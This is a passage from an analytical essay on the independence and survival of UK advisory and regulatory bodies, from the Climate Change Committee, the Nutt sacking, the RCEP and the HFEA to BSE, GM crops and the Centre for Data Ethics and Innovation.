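
The objection is much weaker for policy. Ministers rejected nearly half of the committee's recommendations and gave vague answers to many others, so the committee has not taken the choice of measures away from them. The Act does restrict their ability to let a target lapse quietly. Parliament intended that in 2008, because emissions targets run for decades, longer than governments last. A government that disagrees with the whole arrangement can ask Parliament to repeal the Act.

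### How secure the Act is in late 2026

Two parties now want to abandon the net zero target. Only a handful of MPs voted against the climate bill in 2008, but Holder's *A decisive moment* (2026) reports that both the Conservatives and Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, opposed the seventh carbon budget in June 2026. The Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal the resulting Act, but Ward notes that this depends on their winning a majority at the next general election. Andrew Bowie, a Conservative MP, had a repeal motion on the Commons timetable for 2 September 2026 (UK Parliament, *Ten Minute Rule Motion*, 2026). Such motions let an MP speak briefly for a new law, but they rarely lead to one.

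The Conservative argument is about results as well as cost. "Net Zero isn't working for Britain, and it's not working for the climate," wrote Claire Coutinho, a former energy secretary, in an article that the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That? reposted as *Energy is Prosperity” (Claire Coutinho speaks to the UK people)* (2026). The Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, in *Zero sum game* (2026), blamed the cost of living and a gas price shock for the change of mood, and concluded that the old political consensus "has broken down". Labour MPs hold most of the committee's seats, but Paul (2026), in the Irish Times column *Cop out?*, also found that living costs had displaced the environment among voters' concerns.

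Ministers could also weaken the committee without repealing anything, because they appoint its members and fund it. Averchenkova and her co-authors warned in their 2018 report that budget cuts and slow recruitment threatened the committee's work. It later spent about two years under an interim chair before Nigel Topping took over in 2025.

The Act looks safe for the rest of this Parliament, given the majority of 238 for the seventh budget. After the next general election, due by August 2029, a new government with a Commons majority could repeal the Act and abolish the committee, but it would have to pass a bill through both Houses and defend its reasons in public.

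## What protected independence and what did not

A public body can be secure in law but vulnerable in other ways, as the Climate Change Committee is through its appointments and budget. Independence depends on who appoints and dismisses a body's members, who funds it, who chooses its subjects, whether its members may publish their views, and who can close it. Three of the bodies compared here differed widely in these arrangements.

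| | RCEP | Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs | HFEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | Ministers, in the Crown's name | Home secretary | Health secretary |
| Who pays | Environment department | Home Office | Mostly clinics, through fees |
| Who sets the work | Mostly the commission itself | Ministers and the council | Mostly the Act and applicants for licences |
| Who can close it | Ministers | Parliament | Parliament |

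### The sacking of David Nutt

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 protects the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs by requiring that it exist and that ministers consult it before they change a drug's legal class. But ministers need not take its advice. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the lowest class, but the home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it up to class B.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at Bristol University, chaired the council in 2009. That July he gave a lecture at King's College London at the invitation of the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which published an edited version in late October (Garside, *Open letter to the Home Secretary*). Nutt said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). He also cited a study in which he and his colleagues had ranked alcohol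 as more harmful than most class B drugs. Smith had reprimanded him for earlier remarks.

On 30 October her successor, Alan Johnson, asked Nutt to resign. Johnson wrote that he had "lost confidence in your ability to advise me" (Institute of Alcohol Studies, *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*). The Home Office complained that Nutt's comments made it harder to give the public "clear messages" about the dangers of drugs (Stevenson, *Chief drugs advisor sacked*). Nutt replied that it was the government that was misleading the public (Laurance, 2009, *Sacked*).

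Johnson had an argument for dismissing Nutt. Ministers may classify drugs on grounds other than harm, and a chairman who publicly attacks their decision can leave people unsure who speaks for the government. But Nutt had lectured on his own subject and relied on published research. If advisers can keep their posts only while their public statements suit the minister, nobody can tell whether those who remain are holding something back.

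Two members, Les King and Marion Walker, resigned that weekend. Johnson then met the other 28 to persuade them to stay, and three more left after the meeting, according to a press report reproduced in Cannabis NI's *Three more members of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*. The five resignations embarrassed the government, but Nutt did not get his post back.

The Act protected the council but not its chairman, so Johnson could remove Nutt on his own authority but would have needed Parliament to abolish the council. The embryology Act is stricter about dismissal, letting a minister remove an HFEA member for reasons such as long absence or being unfit for the role. It would be hard to use those grounds to dismiss a member for giving a lecture the minister disliked.

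### Rules on publishing, and the choice of subjects

*Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* (Corbyn, 2009) reported within a week of the sacking that the government had ordered an inquiry into how the drugs council should operate. In March 2010 the government published a short set of rules, the *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Independent advisers may publish their research, speak to the media and make their advice public even when it conflicts with policy. Ministers should not reject advice before it is published, and should explain their reasons if they decide against it. Advisers should respect the right of elected ministers to decide, and neither side should undermine the other's trust.

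The principles would have helped Nutt, but perhaps not enough. They are not law, and a home secretary who wanted to dismiss an adviser as Johnson did could still say that the adviser had damaged trust. The minister would at least have to explain in public why the right to speak did not apply. Parliament also weakened another protection. A 2011 Act removed the 1971 Act's requirement that the drugs council include people from medicine, pharmacy, chemistry and several other fields, which gave ministers more choice over whom to appoint. The embryology Act still fixes a balance between lay and professional members. This limits whom the health department can choose as it recruits the next chair and members, a task listed in the HFEA's *Business plan 2026-2027*.

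Choosing what an advisory body studies can matter as much as choosing its members. The Disability Living Allowance Advisory Board, which advised the work and pensions department on disability benefits, could give advice only when the minister asked for it, and the last request came in November 2008. The UK Government's *Public Bodies Bill Briefing on Bodies Listed in Schedules 1-5* (2011) described it as "in practice defunct" and proposed to close it. The board had become inactive without anyone needing to dismiss its members or cut its budget. The RCEP, by contrast, chose nearly all its own subjects and could take up one that ministers would rather have left alone.

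### How ministers closed the RCEP and the Human Genetics Commission

The coalition government that took office in May 2010 wanted fewer public bodies. In June the environment secretary, Caroline Spelman, told Parliament that her department had more than 80 and that she was applying "three Government tests" to each (Spelman 2010). Under these tests, a body has a case for staying at arm's length if it does technical work, if its work needs political impartiality, or if it has to establish facts independently. The *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* applied the same tests in 2023 and found that the HFEA passed all three.

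The RCEP could plausibly have passed too. But Spelman did not discuss the tests when she announced its abolition on 22 July, in a statement published by Defra. She argued that few organisations could offer environmental advice in 1970, whereas ministers could now consult the research councils, the Royal Society and Foresight, the government's programme for studying the future. This was true, but none of those organisations had the commission's standing job of investigating pollution and reporting to Parliament.

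Spelman was probably not punishing the commission for a particular report. She praised its work, and it was one of many bodies that she closed or cut that summer. Another was the Sustainable Development Commission. She was "not willing simply to delegate" responsibility for sustainability to an external body. Because that commission belonged jointly to the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, she withdrew her own department's funding and left the other governments to decide what to do. It closed the following year.

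Ministers closed the RCEP in 2011 without a vote in Parliament. The Public Bodies Bill, then before Parliament, would give ministers power to reorganise or abolish bodies set up by statute, but the RCEP existed only by royal warrant and so did not need to be included. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Scientists condemn government over cuts to environmental watchdogs* shows that some scientists outside government objected, but the bill contained no clause on the RCEP that they could try to have amended.

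Ministers also closed the Human Genetics Commission, which had no statutory basis either. It had advised them since 1999 on the ethical and social effects of genetics, and its advice in 2001 contributed to a moratorium on insurers' use of genetic test results. After the 2010 review, ministers replaced it with a committee of experts inside the Department of Health, and it closed in 2012. The new committee could supply similar knowledge but was less free to criticise the department publicly.

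### Why the HFEA survived

In July 2010 the Department of Health announced that it would also abolish the HFEA. By 2015 the Care Quality Commission, the hospital regulator, would regulate fertility clinics, and a new Health Research Authority would regulate embryo research. The plan had some logic because, according to the UK Government, the Care Quality Commission already regulated about 80% of HFEA-licensed centres or the premises they were on. Ministers also promised not to change the legal protection of embryos.

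This time, however, they needed Parliament. In March 2011 the Labour peer Baroness Thornton proposed taking the HFEA out of the Public Bodies Bill, and Hansard (2011) records her suspicion that the health department had included it because the department "had to offer something up". She withdrew her amendments after assurances from the health minister, Earl Howe, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *House of Lords debates amendments to Public Bodies Bill*. The government had promised, among other things, not to move any functions until the Health Research Authority had its own statute. In May Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, tried to require an independent assessment of cost-effectiveness first. She lost by 199 votes to 209, as the UK Parliament's *Public Bodies Bill [HL]* (2011) shows.

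The bill became law in December and still covered the HFEA. It let ministers transfer the HFEA's functions but not dissolve it, and the transfer power would lapse after five years. To dissolve the body itself, ministers drafted a clause for a later bill on social care. They had also promised peers a public consultation, which opened in June 2012 with the transfer as the government's preferred option.

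Of the 109 responses, 75% opposed the transfer, according to the Department of Health's *Government response to the consultation on proposals to transfer functions* (2013). The opponents included the British Medical Association, the Wellcome Trust and the Church of England. Their most common fear was that specialist expertise would be lost. Almost half of all respondents doubted that the Care Quality Commission was ready for the work, and a group of MPs and peers pointed to recent scandals at providers the commission already oversaw.

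The 75% figure slightly overstates support for the HFEA, because the consultation also covered the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of organs and tissue. Among responses about the tissue regulator alone, 36 of 39 opposed the change, compared with 27 of 40 among those about the HFEA alone. The British Fertility Society, which represents many of the professionals whom the HFEA regulates, wanted the transfer, arguing that IVF had become ordinary medicine. The HFEA's supporters came largely from the wider medical and research world.

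In January 2013 ministers gave up the transfer and dropped the clause that would have allowed abolition (Hansard, 2013). They asked Justin McCracken, the head of another health agency, to look for savings. *Review of the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority* (McCracken, 2013) found little overlap between the two regulators and recommended merging only their support services, to save an estimated £2.8 million over ten years. In July the government confirmed that both would continue. The HFEA had spent three years not knowing whether it would exist in 2015, and during that time it ran the public consultation on mitochondrial donation.

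The HFEA had three advantages over the RCEP: an Act, a licensing system, and organised supporters who had a chance to be heard. Other bodies affected by the same legislation help to distinguish the effects of these advantages.

Being established by an Act did not guarantee a body's survival. The Administrative Justice and Tribunals Council, a small advisory body that oversaw tribunals, was created by an Act in 2007. The government abolished it in 2013, despite losing a vote in the Lords over its future. The HFEA's statute mainly slowed ministers down. They spent two and a half years trying to close it, through a bill, a second draft bill and a consultation, before changing their minds. The RCEP, by contrast, was gone within a year of Spelman's announcement.

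Licensing alone did not protect a body either. Ministers merged the National Lottery Commission, which licensed the lottery's operator, into the Gambling Commission in 2013. But the HFEA's licensing role did guarantee that somebody would have to continue its work. No minister proposed letting clinics create embryos unsupervised, so the argument was about who should supervise them, and the proposed successor looked weak. By contrast, ministers could say that civil servants and learned societies would cover the RCEP's work, and no clinic would close or patient suffer if ministers were wrong.

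The HFEA's supporters probably decided the outcome. In the January statement, the health minister cited the respondents' warning about expertise as the reason for the reversal. The HFEA had also cut its costs by 25% since the review began, so closing it would have saved less money. The RCEP had supporters too, but they had no comparable opportunity to use their influence. Most likely, ministers had to argue for closing the HFEA only because it had a statute, and its supporters won that argument.

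The protection has lasted. The *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* considered the same transfer again in 2023 and rejected it. The review pointed out that the Care Quality Commission works only in England, whereas the HFEA covers the whole United Kingdom, and that ministers would still need a new Act.

### Licence fees and departmental grants

The RCEP cost about £1 million a year near the end of its life, all of it paid by the department whose policies it most often criticised. The HFEA is larger and gets most of its money from clinics. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025-2026* (2026) lists an operating income of £6.8 million, nearly all from fees, and a government grant of £1.135 million. The grant was unusually large because it included about £740,000 to replace old computer systems. Without that, it would have been roughly 5% of the total.

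Clinics pay the HFEA a fee for each treatment cycle. The fee was £85 for IVF in 2022–23, and the HFEA has since agreed to raise it to between £115 and £120 for 2026–27, subject to talks with the health department and the Treasury. As long as the law obliges clinics to pay, a minister cannot shut down the HFEA by withdrawing a grant, the way Spelman shut down the Sustainable Development Commission. An advisory body such as the Climate Change Committee has no such income, because nobody needs its permission for anything.

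Fees have not made the HFEA financially independent of ministers. It needs their agreement and the Treasury's to introduce a new fee structure. Treasury rules let it charge clinics only for the cost of regulating them. The Act forbids it to use fees to fund the service that tells donor-conceived people about their donors, so that service depends on the grant.

Fee income is also volatile. It fell by 18% in 2020–21, when the pandemic interrupted treatment. In 2025–26 clinics carried out fewer cycles than the HFEA had forecast and its spending rose by 20%, so it had to postpone recruitment and ask the department to cover the shortfall. A fixed grant would have been more predictable, though a minister could have cut it.

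A regulator may also come to depend on the businesses it regulates. The HFEA earns more when clinics treat more patients, and it loses income if it suspends a clinic. A clinic that carries out a thousand cycles a year pays £120,000, at £120 a cycle, which is less than 2% of the HFEA's income. A commercial group with many clinics would matter more. There is little sign of this problem so far, and clinics cannot withhold the fee in protest at a decision. McCracken recommended a permanent group in which clinics could question the charges, without giving them a say over who gets a licence.

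### Distance and access

The history of the RCEP suggests that a body can be too distant from government. Owens found that the RCEP needed officials' trust. In a 2015 seminar, summarised by the University of Oxford, she also stressed its position where "personal, professional, epistemic and policy networks" met ("epistemic" here refers to communities of experts). Members who knew officials could find out which decisions were coming, what evidence a department had and which objections it was likely to raise.

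Such contact is risky for an adviser who can be overruled before publication or dismissed after it. But the commission's members chose the subject, had careers elsewhere and settled their own conclusions, so they could talk to officials without giving them a veto. These contacts helped the commission get its reports considered, but they did not save it from a new government that was closing dozens of public bodies.

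Advisers can also be too close to the department they advise. In January 2011, when the RCEP was about to close, Spelman (2011) announced a new model for her department's science council in *Independent Review of the Science Advisory Council to DEFRA*, following a review of the department's 18 scientific and technical advisory bodies. Committees like these see officials regularly and can answer a technical question quickly, but they are less well placed to spend two years on a question the department has not asked.

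The HFEA has the opposite difficulty, which is its distance from ministers. This matters very little for everyday decisions, because the HFEA can refuse a licence without consulting a minister, but it needs ministers' time to get the Act changed. The 2023 review found that the health department's small sponsorship team knew the HFEA well and spoke to it often, but that the department relied on a few individuals. The review also recommended reviving the lapsed annual accountability meetings with ministers.

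The distance a body needs from ministers therefore depends on the task. Ministers should have no say in its licensing decisions, the conclusions of its reports or whether it publishes them. Before and after those decisions, the body benefits from regular contact with the people who will have to act on its work. Secure tenure makes that contact safer, because members who cannot lose their posts for disagreeing have less reason to soften their advice to keep their access. Nutt had a formal right to advise the home secretary and regular dealings with the Home Office, but he did not have secure tenure.

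## How expertise and public consent were won or lost

Secure tenure lets advisers speak freely, but whether their advice is sound and the public accepts the result depends partly on who they are. The HFEA and the RCEP each brought in people from outside the narrow field under discussion, and each kept a good reputation. Ministers also relied on scientific advisers over BSE in cattle and over companies' plans to grow genetically modified (GM) crops, but in both cases the public stopped trusting them.

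### Who sat on the HFEA and the RCEP

Schedule 1 to the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* limits whom the health secretary can appoint to the HFEA. The chair and deputy chair cannot be anyone who is or has been a doctor, has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or has helped to commission or fund research that uses them. People with these backgrounds must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members, and must include at least one doctor and at least one person who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos. If there were twelve other members, four or five would come from medicine or embryo research, and the rest would be lay members, meaning people who do not practise the profession or science that the body oversees. The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) still cite this schedule.

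The upper limit keeps doctors and researchers in a minority. The lower limit is just as useful, because a committee without specialists would struggle to tell when a clinic's explanation of an accident was poor. The rule on the chair excludes even a retired family doctor who never treated an infertile patient. Parliament gave up many able candidates so that nobody could accuse the profession of policing itself. The Voluntary Licensing Authority of the 1980s had been open to that charge.

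A lay chair has to rely on colleagues and staff to explain the science. The *Independent review of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA)* concluded in 2023 that the HFEA's effectiveness depended on the breadth of its members' experience and on the support they got from its managers.

The RCEP had few lay members in the HFEA's sense, because most of its members were academics. In 2006 it had 14 members, including the chairman. They came from the biological, physical and social sciences, and some had worked in industry or agriculture. Lawton and colleagues explain that people called it a "committee of experts" rather than an "expert committee" because of this mixture. An expert committee on lead would have consisted of toxicologists and other specialists in lead. On the RCEP, a toxicologist had to convince an economist and an ecologist, who might question what toxicologists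 took for granted. Lawton and colleagues think this often allowed the commission to see familiar problems in a new way.

Members usually served for about six years and spoke for themselves rather than for an industry or a campaign, as members of a "stakeholder body" do. Commission members could therefore change position during a study without asking an organisation for permission.

### The Southwood working party's advice on BSE

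BSE is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. It spread through feed that contained the remains of other animals. In April 1988 the agriculture and health ministers appointed four scientists, under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on the dangers to animals and people. Southwood had chaired the RCEP when it recommended removing lead from petrol. According to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*, none of the four had active research experience of spongiform diseases, the group that includes BSE.

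Accounts differ on whether Southwood's group was free to recommend expensive measures. Southwood later testified that Sir Derek Andrews, the agriculture ministry's most senior official, had told him beforehand that he hoped the group's advice would not increase public spending. Andrews replied that no record supported this, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998).

The working party acted quickly at first. Ministers had already banned the suspect feed for cattle and sheep in July 1988, and on the working party's interim advice they also ordered the slaughter of cattle suspected of having BSE and kept their carcasses and milk out of the food supply.

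The final report reached ministers on 9 February 1989. Its main conclusion, as recorded in Hansard, was that the risk to humans "appears remote". The working party reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease that had existed in British sheep for over 200 years without any evidence that people caught it. If BSE behaved like scrapie, eating beef would pose little risk. But the working party warned that the implications would be serious if its assessment was wrong.

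The working party's advice on food was hard to reconcile with its confidence. It thought that baby food makers should avoid using cattle brain, spinal cord, spleen, intestines and thymus, but saw no need for special labels on other products containing brain or spleen. Slaughtering sick cattle also missed infected animals that did not yet look ill, whose organs could still go into pies and sausages. The later public inquiry criticised the working party for not pointing out this possible risk, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE*.

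### How ministers turned uncertainty into reassurance

Baroness Trumpington, a junior agriculture minister, announced the findings to the House of Lords in a written answer. She reported the conclusion and the warning accurately. But when she described the government's own position, she called the risk "very remote" and said ministers were taking further steps "as a matter of extreme prudence". They made it illegal to sell baby food containing the suspect organs, began watching for changes in the pattern of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a human brain disease, and set up a committee on research. These measures were sensible, but the government's language made them sound unnecessary.

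Over the next few years, scientists learned more about BSE and began to doubt that it would behave like scrapie, but ministers and officials kept telling people that beef was safe to eat. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, which has since killed more than 170 people in Britain.

The BSE Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the senior judge Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. Its *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* found that the government had not concealed the new scientific knowledge, but nobody had told the public that transmission to humans now looked more likely. The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers* reported the inquiry's view that the government had believed the risk was remote and was preoccupied with preventing alarm, but had not lied. Many of those in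 charge could see the possible danger, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen", according to a passage quoted in The Independent.

According to a summary by the Health Foundation, a charity, the inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake that had left the public feeling betrayed. The inquiry concluded that "uncertainty can justify action". It recommended that governments take reasonable precautions even when a risk to people seems unlikely, and that they be open about what they do not know.

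Southwood had already acted on this principle in the RCEP's report on lead, so a habit of waiting for proof cannot explain the BSE advice. The commission knew roughly what level of lead was dangerous, but nobody knew what dose of BSE, if any, would infect a person. The working party was also a temporary group of four that answered to ministers with an urgent problem.

With more specialists, the working party might have noticed the danger from cattle that did not yet look ill. It might equally have still trusted scrapie as a guide, since that was the disease specialists knew best. Better advice in 1989 would not have prevented the later failure to tell the public that the advice was out of date. The working party had disbanded, so ministers could keep citing its judgement after its members were no longer responsible for correcting it.

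### Licences for genetically modified crops

A GM crop contains genes that scientists have altered or added in the laboratory. Most early ones resisted insects or tolerated a particular weedkiller, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill the weeds but not the crop. The Environmental Protection Act 1990, which followed the RCEP's report on engineered organisms, made it illegal to release such a plant without consent. It also required ministers to appoint an expert advisory committee, known as the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment.

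European law added further stages. A company that wanted to sell GM seed applied to one member state with an assessment of the risks to health and the environment. If that country was satisfied, the European Commission's scientists examined the application and the other member states voted on it. The company then needed separate approvals for the seed and for the weedkiller. *GM Crops in the UK* (2004), Parliament's briefing for MPs, reports that no GM crop had yet obtained every approval needed to grow it in Britain.

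The system was therefore at least as cautious on paper as embryo licensing, but it did not reassure people. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how retailers withdrew a GM tomato paste, shipments of unlabelled GM soya caused anger, and scientists argued in public about whether GM potatoes were safe to eat. In polls collected in Ipsos' *GM Food*, support for GM food fell from 31% in 1996 to 22% in 1998, and opposition rose from 50% to 58%. The pollsters used different methods in the two years, so the size of the change is uncertain.

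The expert committee could assess whether a crop would damage health or the environment. The public also cared about whether Britain needed these crops, who would profit, and who would compensate an organic farmer whose harvest became contaminated. The committee's scientists had no special authority on these questions.

### The farm-scale trials and the biotechnology commission

In 1998 English Nature, the government's adviser on wildlife, warned that crops tolerant to weedkiller might harm countryside plants and insects. Ministers agreed to test this in farmers' fields, and the industry agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until the trials ended. Researchers compared four GM crops with their conventional equivalents. Protesters tried to destroy the plants at some of the sites, which led to arrests.

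The results for three of the crops came out in October 2003. Fields of GM beet and GM spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds than conventional fields, and so fewer insects and seeds for birds to eat. GM maize was better for many kinds of wildlife than conventional maize. In each case the cause was the weedkiller the farmer could use, not any direct effect of the altered genes.

A committee of MPs rejected the favourable result for maize because the conventional maize had been treated with atrazine, a powerful weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban. This had made the GM crop look better by comparison. BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004) quotes the committee's demand that the government "permit no commercial planting" before new tests. On the same day, *Nature* published an assessment by other scientists that took account of the atrazine ban. The environment secretary,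 Margaret Beckett, said it showed that the result was still valid.

The Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission pointed out in 2001, while the trials were still running, that even a perfect trial would answer only a question about farmland wildlife. The government had created the commission the year before, after the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended an independent body that would consider public values along with the science. Its members included supporters and critics of GM crops. Its report, *Crops on Trial*, urged ministers to "expose, respect and embrace the differences of view which exist", and to hold a wide public debate before deciding whether to allow commercial growing. Ministers accepted in January 2002 that the trials alone could not settle the matter, as Just Food's *Public debate on GM crops before commercialisation, says Beckett* reported.

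The commission's breadth was sometimes a handicap. In 2003 it recommended legally enforceable rules to keep GM material in ordinary crops below 0.9%, the level at which European law required a label. It wanted a lower limit for organic crops, but its members could not agree on a figure. Organic certifiers were then using 0.1%, the smallest amount tests could detect.

### The "GM Nation?" debate

The government paid for the debate but put an independent board in charge. The board was made up of members of the biotechnology commission and others from across the range of opinion. In November 2002 it held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people each. Eight of the workshops were with members of the public who had taken no active part in the controversy. The questions for the national debate, which ran for six weeks from 3 June 2003, came from their concerns.

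Anyone could attend a meeting. About 1,000 people went to six large regional events. Councils and similar organisations ran about 40 meetings, and there were more than 600 smaller local ones. The organisers estimated total attendance at 20,000. People could also complete a form, on paper or online, with 13 statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions. They returned 36,557 forms.

The board knew that volunteers might not be typical, so it recruited 77 people, chosen to reflect the population, for ten discussion groups. The Open University notes that these groups excluded anyone who already knew much about GM or had been involved in the argument. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings its members researched the subject themselves and kept diaries.

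The people who returned forms were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. The official report, part of which the campaign group GMWatch reproduced in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003), analysed a random sample of 2,045 answers to the open question about when GM crops would be acceptable. In that sample, 54% never wanted them grown in Britain, and 18% would accept them only if there was no risk of cross-contamination. Of everyone who returned a form, 8% were happy to eat GM food.

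The organisers' critics replied that the participants had chosen themselves. The environment committee of the House of Commons thought the debate was worthwhile but a missed opportunity, because it had not reached many people beyond those who already held views. It partly blamed the short timetable and small budget. Michael Meacher, an environment minister until that summer, told the Open University that the funding had been "cheese-paring" because the government did not want too many people to take part. South-west England had 8% of the population but returned 22% of the forms, and few respondents were under 25.

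The industry's trade body went further, saying that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms, according to the journalist Michael McCarthy. Malcolm Grant, who chaired both the commission and the debate, rejected this. His board had checked 200 of the written comments and found only three that used the same list of questions. That check could detect copied text, but not whether campaign groups had encouraged supporters to reply.

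Asking the same questions of people who did not volunteer is a better test. In the weeks after the debate ended, Rowe and colleagues, its official evaluators, commissioned a face-to-face survey of 1,363 people selected to represent the British population.

| Statement | Agreed on the debate's forms | Agreed in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
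| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers, for example through cheaper food | 14% | 45% |

The debate therefore gave a fair picture of the public's worries but greatly exaggerated how certain people were that nothing good could come of GM crops. In the survey, 36% of people opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither, so Britain in 2003 was more undecided than hostile.

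The ten discussion groups are harder to interpret. The official report found that their members became more concerned as they learned more, although they were more willing than committed opponents to accept that GM might eventually be useful. This is some evidence that ignorance was not the only reason the public disliked GM crops. But the groups were small and met at the height of a national argument, when much of the information they found would have come from campaigners on either side.

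### The decision of March 2004

Beckett announced the government's decision on 9 March 2004. On the scientists' advice, Britain would oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape commercially under the management used in the trials, and would agree in principle to GM maize under strict conditions. The Conservative spokesman, John Whittingdale, asked why ministers had held a debate if they meant to ignore it (Hansard, 2004). He said it had shown that 90% of the public were opposed, although the participants were volunteers and not a representative sample. Beckett replied that the biotechnology commission had never intended the debate to be a referendum.

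She was right about that, and the public debate was only one of three studies, alongside reviews of the science and the economics. But the debate had little visible effect on the outcome. Rowe and colleagues concluded that ministers made policy on other grounds, "with no clear input from the debate results". People who had given up an evening to take part could reasonably wonder what it was for. The biotechnology commission had more success as an adviser. Ministers had held the debate at its request, and Beckett adopted its proposal for a legally backed code of practice to protect neighbouring farms.

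The GM maize project ended when the company pulled out despite a cautious approval, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Select committee report on GM crops endorses Council* reports that the government also abolished the biotechnology commission in 2004.

### Why embryo research kept consent and GM crops did not

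Parliament has kept embryo research legal since 1990 with little sign of a public revolt, while GM crops never became established on British farms. This happened even though embryo research offended some people's deepest beliefs and GM crops had harmed nobody, as far as the government's scientists could tell. Visible benefits probably explain more of this difference than clear limits do, and broad membership explains the least.

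The biotechnology commission is the main reason to doubt that membership matters much. Its members held a wider range of opinions than the HFEA's, and it recommended one of the largest public debates a British government had held, but it did not win consent for GM crops. However, public opinion had already turned against GM crops by 2000, and the commission could only advise. Lay members may matter more on a body like the HFEA, which can act on their objections by refusing a licence. Even so, few patients could name anyone who sits on the HFEA, so its membership is more likely to have reassured MPs and groups that follow the subject closely than the public directly.

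Clear limits seem a stronger explanation for public consent. When the UK government was preparing to reform the embryology Act, it linked public confidence in new science to "clear boundaries and controls". The 14-day rule made clear what scientists would never be allowed to do. Regulators of GM crops instead judged each crop on its merits. This was scientifically defensible, since the trials had found one crop better for wildlife and two worse, but it meant that worried citizens had no assurance that anything had been ruled out in advance.

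A limit on GM crops would also have been harder to keep, because pollen can't be recovered once it has spread, whereas a laboratory can destroy an embryo on the fourteenth day. Many of those who filled in the forms would have accepted GM crops if there was no risk of cross-contamination, but no regulator could honestly have promised that. The 0.9% threshold was a workable compromise for most farmers, but organic farmers saw it as permission to contaminate.

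However, the same limit had already been proposed when MPs voted for Enoch Powell's ban in 1985, so it can't fully explain why they consented in 1990. By then the case for the research also included the prospect of preventing inherited disease.

The GM evidence also suggests that consent depended partly on perceived benefits. The government's own economic study concluded that existing GM crops offered British farmers only small advantages. In the representative survey, 34% of people saw no benefit to themselves from GM food, and 14% thought it a good thing, compared with 59% for genetic testing for inherited disease. On the debate's forms, a majority answered against GM on every statement except the one that some non-food crops might have useful medical benefits. Beckett told MPs that a million people already depended on insulin made with GM technology. People were evidently more favourable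 to a use of genetics when they could imagine a patient who needed it.

People gave much less weight to benefits that were far in the future or went to somebody else. More than half of those surveyed agreed that GM crops could help developing countries, but only 13% supported GM food. IVF patients choose the treatment and get the baby if it works, whereas a shopper in 1998 could be eating unlabelled GM soya without having chosen it or paying any less for it. Having a choice may matter as much as the benefit itself, and the surveys cannot separate the two effects.

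Timing also favoured embryo research. Parliament debated it for years before a regulator opened, and the HFEA later consulted the public on mitochondrial donation before any clinic could offer it. The government asked the public about GM crops only after GM food had been in shops for years, companies had invested in the seeds, and campaigners had spent years opposing the crops.

The memory of BSE also hurt public trust in how GM food was regulated. Ministers had told people for years that their beef was safe, and by 2003 people put very little trust in what ministers said about food safety. In the 2003 survey only 19% of people were confident that the government regulated GM food adequately, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. The HFEA kept its reputation through the same years, so the damage did not spread to every kind of science.

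## The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an AI ethics body without a statute

In February 2016 Geoff Mulgan, then chief executive of the innovation foundation Nesta, proposed a Machine Intelligence Commission to protect the public interest as companies and governments began to rely on algorithms. He wanted Britain to avoid repeating with AI the mistakes it had made with GM crops. His paper *A machine intelligence commission for the UK* drew on human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy, fields that he thought had shown how to earn public trust and build new industries.

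In 2018 the government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a similar purpose but no power to inspect anything. Ministers promised to put it in statute, but dropped the promise in 2021 and closed its advisory board in 2023.

### The powers Mulgan proposed

Mulgan wanted an institution that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" technology as it developed. That July, his colleagues Harry Armstrong and Lydia Nicholas described its powers in more detail in a workshop paper printed in the British Academy and Royal Society's *Connecting debates on the governance of data and its uses*. The commission would start with strong powers to investigate and make recommendations, "much like" the RCEP, which ministers had closed five years earlier. It would look at how organisations used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer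 wrote. It would expose bad design and identify where formal regulation was needed. In time it might set standards, regulate and impose fines itself, or advise which existing agencies should do so.

Although Mulgan cited human fertilisation, the commission would not have licensed anyone at first. Armstrong and Nicholas thought the government needed to know how people were using AI systems before it could write rules for them.

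### What the government created in 2018

Ministers announced the centre in the Budget of November 2017. In July 2018, Nesta described it as the Machine Intelligence Commission "now being implemented". This overstated Nesta's role and how closely the centre resembled the proposed commission. The Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017) gives some of the credit to a working group of the Royal Society and the British Academy. The centre's terms of reference, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), left out the power that most distinguished Mulgan's plan.

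| | Commission proposed in 2016 | Centre created in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Strong powers to investigate how organisations used AI | Could commission research and consult, but not compel anyone to answer |
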